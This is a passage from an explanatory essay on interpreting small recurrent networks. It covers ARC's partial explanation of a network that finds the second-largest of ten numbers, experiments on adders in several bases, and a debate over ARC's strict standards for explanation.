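A network with four units and 32 parameters finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. Checking its regions one at a time would already take too much computation to meet ARC's standards for an explanation. ARC instead used approximate symmetries in the weights to cover several regions with one calculation. The resulting accuracy estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC believes it "more-or-less" understands the network, though it is less sure than in the smaller case. The analysis also led to a hand-built network for the same task that is 99.99% accurate.

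The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. In the two-unit network, the first number can be positive or negative, and the second number splits each of these cases into three, which gives the six wedges. If every further number split each region into three, ten numbers would give $2 \times 3^9 = 39{,}366$ regions. With 16 units, a new number can switch each unit on or off, so it can split a region into 17 pieces or more. Nine such splits would give about 240 billion regions. A trained network may have far fewer, but even at one bit of checking per region, the total would soon exceed the 13,824 bits that 432 weights occupy at 32 bits each.

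Parameter counts don't reflect this growth, because a recurrent network reuses its weights at every step. *Competing with sampling* presents what ARC believes is a competitive method for estimating the average output of feed-forward networks with random weights. ARC expects random recurrent networks to be much harder, because reusing the same weights can create structure that is very unlikely to arise in a feed-forward network.

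An adder avoids this growth because it needs to keep only the carry after each column, so the proofs by induction described earlier needed to cover only one column. Nobody has found a comparably small summary of what the 16-unit network retains between numbers.

### Five units out of sixteen

That network reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. ARC began with two units, numbered 2 and 4, that receive almost nothing from the other fourteen. To a good approximation, their updates are

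$$u_2' = \max(0,\ u_2 + u_4), \qquad u_4' = \max(0,\ x - u_2 - u_4)$$

Together the two units store the largest number so far, or 0 if every number was negative. Unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number beat the previous record, and unit 2 holds the previous record. Units 6 and 7 use these values:

$$u_6' = \max(0,\ u_2 - x), \qquad u_7' = \max(0,\ u_2 + u_4 - x)$$

For the numbers 3, 5 and 2, the four units go through these values:

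| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 6 | Unit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Adding the latest number, 2, to unit 7 gives 5, the largest of the three numbers. Adding it to unit 6 gives 3, the largest number excluding the 5. Unit 1 does something similar but excludes the number before the 5, which in this example is the 3.

These leave-one-out maxima are useful because leaving out the largest number gives the second-largest, while leaving out any other number gives the largest. ARC built a 22-unit network by hand that computes all ten maxima and reaches 99% accuracy. The floor at 0 in these formulas may cause some of the errors. If at most one of the ten numbers is positive, the formulas give 0 instead of the second-largest. That happens in 11 of 1,024 cases, or 1.1%, though ARC doesn't say whether these are the cases that fail.

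The trained network doesn't seem to be a smaller copy of this design. Most of its other 11 units have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to units in the hand-built network. The formulas for the five understood units are approximate, and their errors matter more as more formulas build on them.

After ARC published the problem, one reader fitted the recurrent inputs to units 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, using coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest arrived. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.992, falling to about 0.95 on some subsets. ARC's formulas predict this pattern for unit 6, whose recurrent input is the second-largest number if the largest has just arrived and the largest number otherwise. The reader had not worked out how the network's weights produce the pattern in general, or how the network tracks the position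 of the second-largest number.

Keane, the commenter who measured the local stretching described earlier, also simplified the input by setting every number except the two largest to zero. The network was 100% accurate on these inputs, and the set of active units became predictable after a large number arrived. One can then combine all the later steps into one linear map for each pair of positions, which leaves 90 maps to study instead of possibly billions of regions. In Keane's account, the hidden state moves along a spiral, and the output layer reads the position from the state's angle. An offset about a quarter as large indicates which of the two numbers came first. Ablating almost any unit reduced accuracy dramatically.

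This description covers how the network gets answers right but leaves out the inputs that make it fail. When the other eight numbers are removed, the network makes no errors on ordinary sequences. An estimate based on only two numbers would therefore put the accuracy at 100% instead of 95.3%, and sampling about 20 runs gives an estimate with an error of about that size. In the discussion, a commenter asked Keane to estimate the accuracy mechanistically, by deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them in runs.

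ARC has posed the same problem as an open challenge, which is to match the accuracy of sampling on this network for any given amount of computation. Since one estimate could be close by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered copies. It would consider success a major research breakthrough.

### Units, weights and the parts in use

If size alone limited interpretation, the networks in this table would become harder to explain from top to bottom.

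| Network | Hidden units | How far the explanation goes |
|---|---|---|
| Binary adder trained by gradient descent | 2 | Short program extracted |
| Adders in bases 3 to 7, trained in the same way | 2 | No correct program extracted |
| Binary adder found by description length | 3 | Proof for all lengths |
| Second-largest of ten, trained | 16 | Formulas for five units |
| Base 4 adder trained with noise | 20 | Automaton with 14 clusters |
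| Second-largest of ten, built by hand | 22 | Known by construction |
| Addition modulo 113 | 256 | Inputs and final state described |

Network size and task complexity do not limit interpretation. The hand-built network for finding the second-largest number is clearer and more accurate than the trained one, although it has 726 parameters and the trained one has 432. Its extra units let it represent each leave-one-out maximum separately, whereas a trained network with fewer units may have to use each unit for several purposes. The base 4 adder uses only six of its 20 units, and the 256-unit network computes in a few dozen directions at most. For these two networks, the number of units is a poor guide to how much there is to explain.

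Extra units can also make a network follow a simple formula more closely. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) builds feed-forward networks for modular addition by hand and measures how their accuracy changes with width. These are the results for the version that uses cosine waves in both layers:

| Hidden units | ReLU units | Squaring units |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4% | 20% |
| 32 | 13% | 62% |
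| 64 | 37% | 96% |

As the network gets wider, the unwanted terms described earlier average out more completely, and the paper proves that the accuracy of the ReLU version approaches 100%. The formula is the same at every width, so a wider network is no harder to describe, and the formula describes its behaviour more accurately. Squaring units are far more accurate than ReLU units at each width.

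A larger network is still harder to interpret, because someone who doesn't know the formula in advance has more weights to search and because a wider network can contain several mechanisms that give the same answer. But the number of quantities a network uses, and the number of ways they interact, would probably predict the difficulty better than the number of units. By that measure the trained 16-unit network is large, because nearly every unit contributes and most connect to many others.

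### How complex the task is

The task limits how simple a network can be. However it is trained, a network that multiplies exactly and reads one pair of digits at a time needs a million states after three pairs. A complete table of that many states can't explain how the network works, so an explanation would have to describe the stored digits and the operations on them instead.

The state count doesn't measure how long that description has to be. Finding the second-largest of ten real numbers exactly requires more states than any finite machine has, because the two numbers to remember can take infinitely many values, but the program is shorter than one for long multiplication. So neither the task nor the modest number of weights can explain why the 16-unit network is hard to understand. Much of the difficulty must come from the particular solution that training found.

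MIPS, the method of Michaud and colleagues, recovered a program for addition in base 2 but failed in larger bases. The number of states, counting both the carry and the digit to be written, rises only from four in base 2 to fourteen in base 7, which a person could easily list. The failures therefore show that moderate growth was too much for MIPS, but they are weak evidence that the task had become too complex to interpret by any method.

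### Two results for addition in base 4

Oliva and Lago-Fernández obtained a readable automaton from a network that adds in the same base where MIPS failed. They trained their network with noise, but the two experiments also differ in almost every other way, so the noise may not explain the different results.

| | MIPS experiment | Noise-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 2 | 20, of which 6 active |
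| Nonlinearity in the update | Separate layer of ReLU units | Tanh |
| Output | One number | A probability for each digit |
| Pressure on the hidden states | Search for the smallest accurate network | Noise and a penalty on weights |
| Form of the explanation | Formulas in a program | Table of transitions between clusters |
| Result | No correct program | 14 clusters with fixed transitions |

The last two rows matter most for the comparison. Oliva and Lago-Fernández count a table of 238 transitions as a success, whereas MIPS succeeds only if it compresses its table into short formulas. In base 4, MIPS may have found the right states and failed only to find the formula.

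Two further experiments would settle much of this. The first is to plot the two-unit network's hidden states. If they form tight groups, the tool was at fault, but if they are spread out, retraining with noise might help. The second is to run MIPS on the noise-trained network. Its lattice search should have little trouble there, because the active units sit near the evenly spaced values −1 and 1. If MIPS still found no program, the formula search would be the likely cause.

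The evidence so far suggests that the task sets the minimum a correct network must remember, which is very little for addition, while training determines how the network stores it and whether the solution is exact. The network may store it in separate clusters, in a few directions or mixed together across shared units. Oliva and Lago-Fernández saw such a difference between networks trained with and without noise. An analyst can recognise only the forms that the chosen tool can detect, so failing to find a clear structure doesn't by itself show that the network lacks one.

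### Whether the standards ask too much

One can object that ARC's standards would count much useful knowledge as failure. Knowing that one unit holds the carry and that small errors in it shrink helps a great deal in predicting whether an adder will cope with longer numbers, even though this partial explanation doesn't give the accuracy to within a sampling error. Giulianelli and colleagues improved a language model's choice of verb forms by shifting its state along a probe's direction, although they had explained very little of the model. ARC's explanation of five units in the 16-unit network also lets us predict that those units will lose track of the largest number if all the numbers are negative.

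ARC describes its goal as "full, algorithmic understanding", whereas most interpretability research seeks partial, human understanding. ARC writes that an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, provided that an algorithm can use it to make good estimates. A network could therefore meet these standards even if nobody could say in words what it does. A person might also know exactly which procedure a network approximates and still be unable to calculate how often the approximation fails.

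ARC replies that an explanation of most of a network's activity doesn't show whether the rest is harmless. The part that Keane's description leaves out, for example, contains all the errors. A network's usual behaviour can also be badly misleading, as with the Neural GPUs that multiplied long random numbers almost perfectly but failed on 2 × 2 with leading zeros. *Returning to ARC*, which sets out the organisation's plans for 2026, argues that someone who understands why a network is accurate on its training data can predict when it will become less accurate on other data. It also argues that good explanations of neural networks should exist, because these networks differ from other computational systems only in being "quantitatively more complex".

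Those explanations may not be findable with a reasonable amount of effort. ARC is betting that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than producing it by training, and *Returning to ARC* puts the chance of this below 50%. The 432-parameter network counts somewhat against the bet without refuting it, because such a network is easy to train but several capable people have so far failed to explain it.

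How strict the standard should be depends on the question. A carry unit, a table of transitions and an intervention that changes the next digit as predicted would be enough for most purposes to identify the algorithm a digit-serial adder uses. Estimating how often the same adder will fail on rare inputs requires stricter evidence, either a proof that its approximations never affect a digit or a calculation of how often they do.
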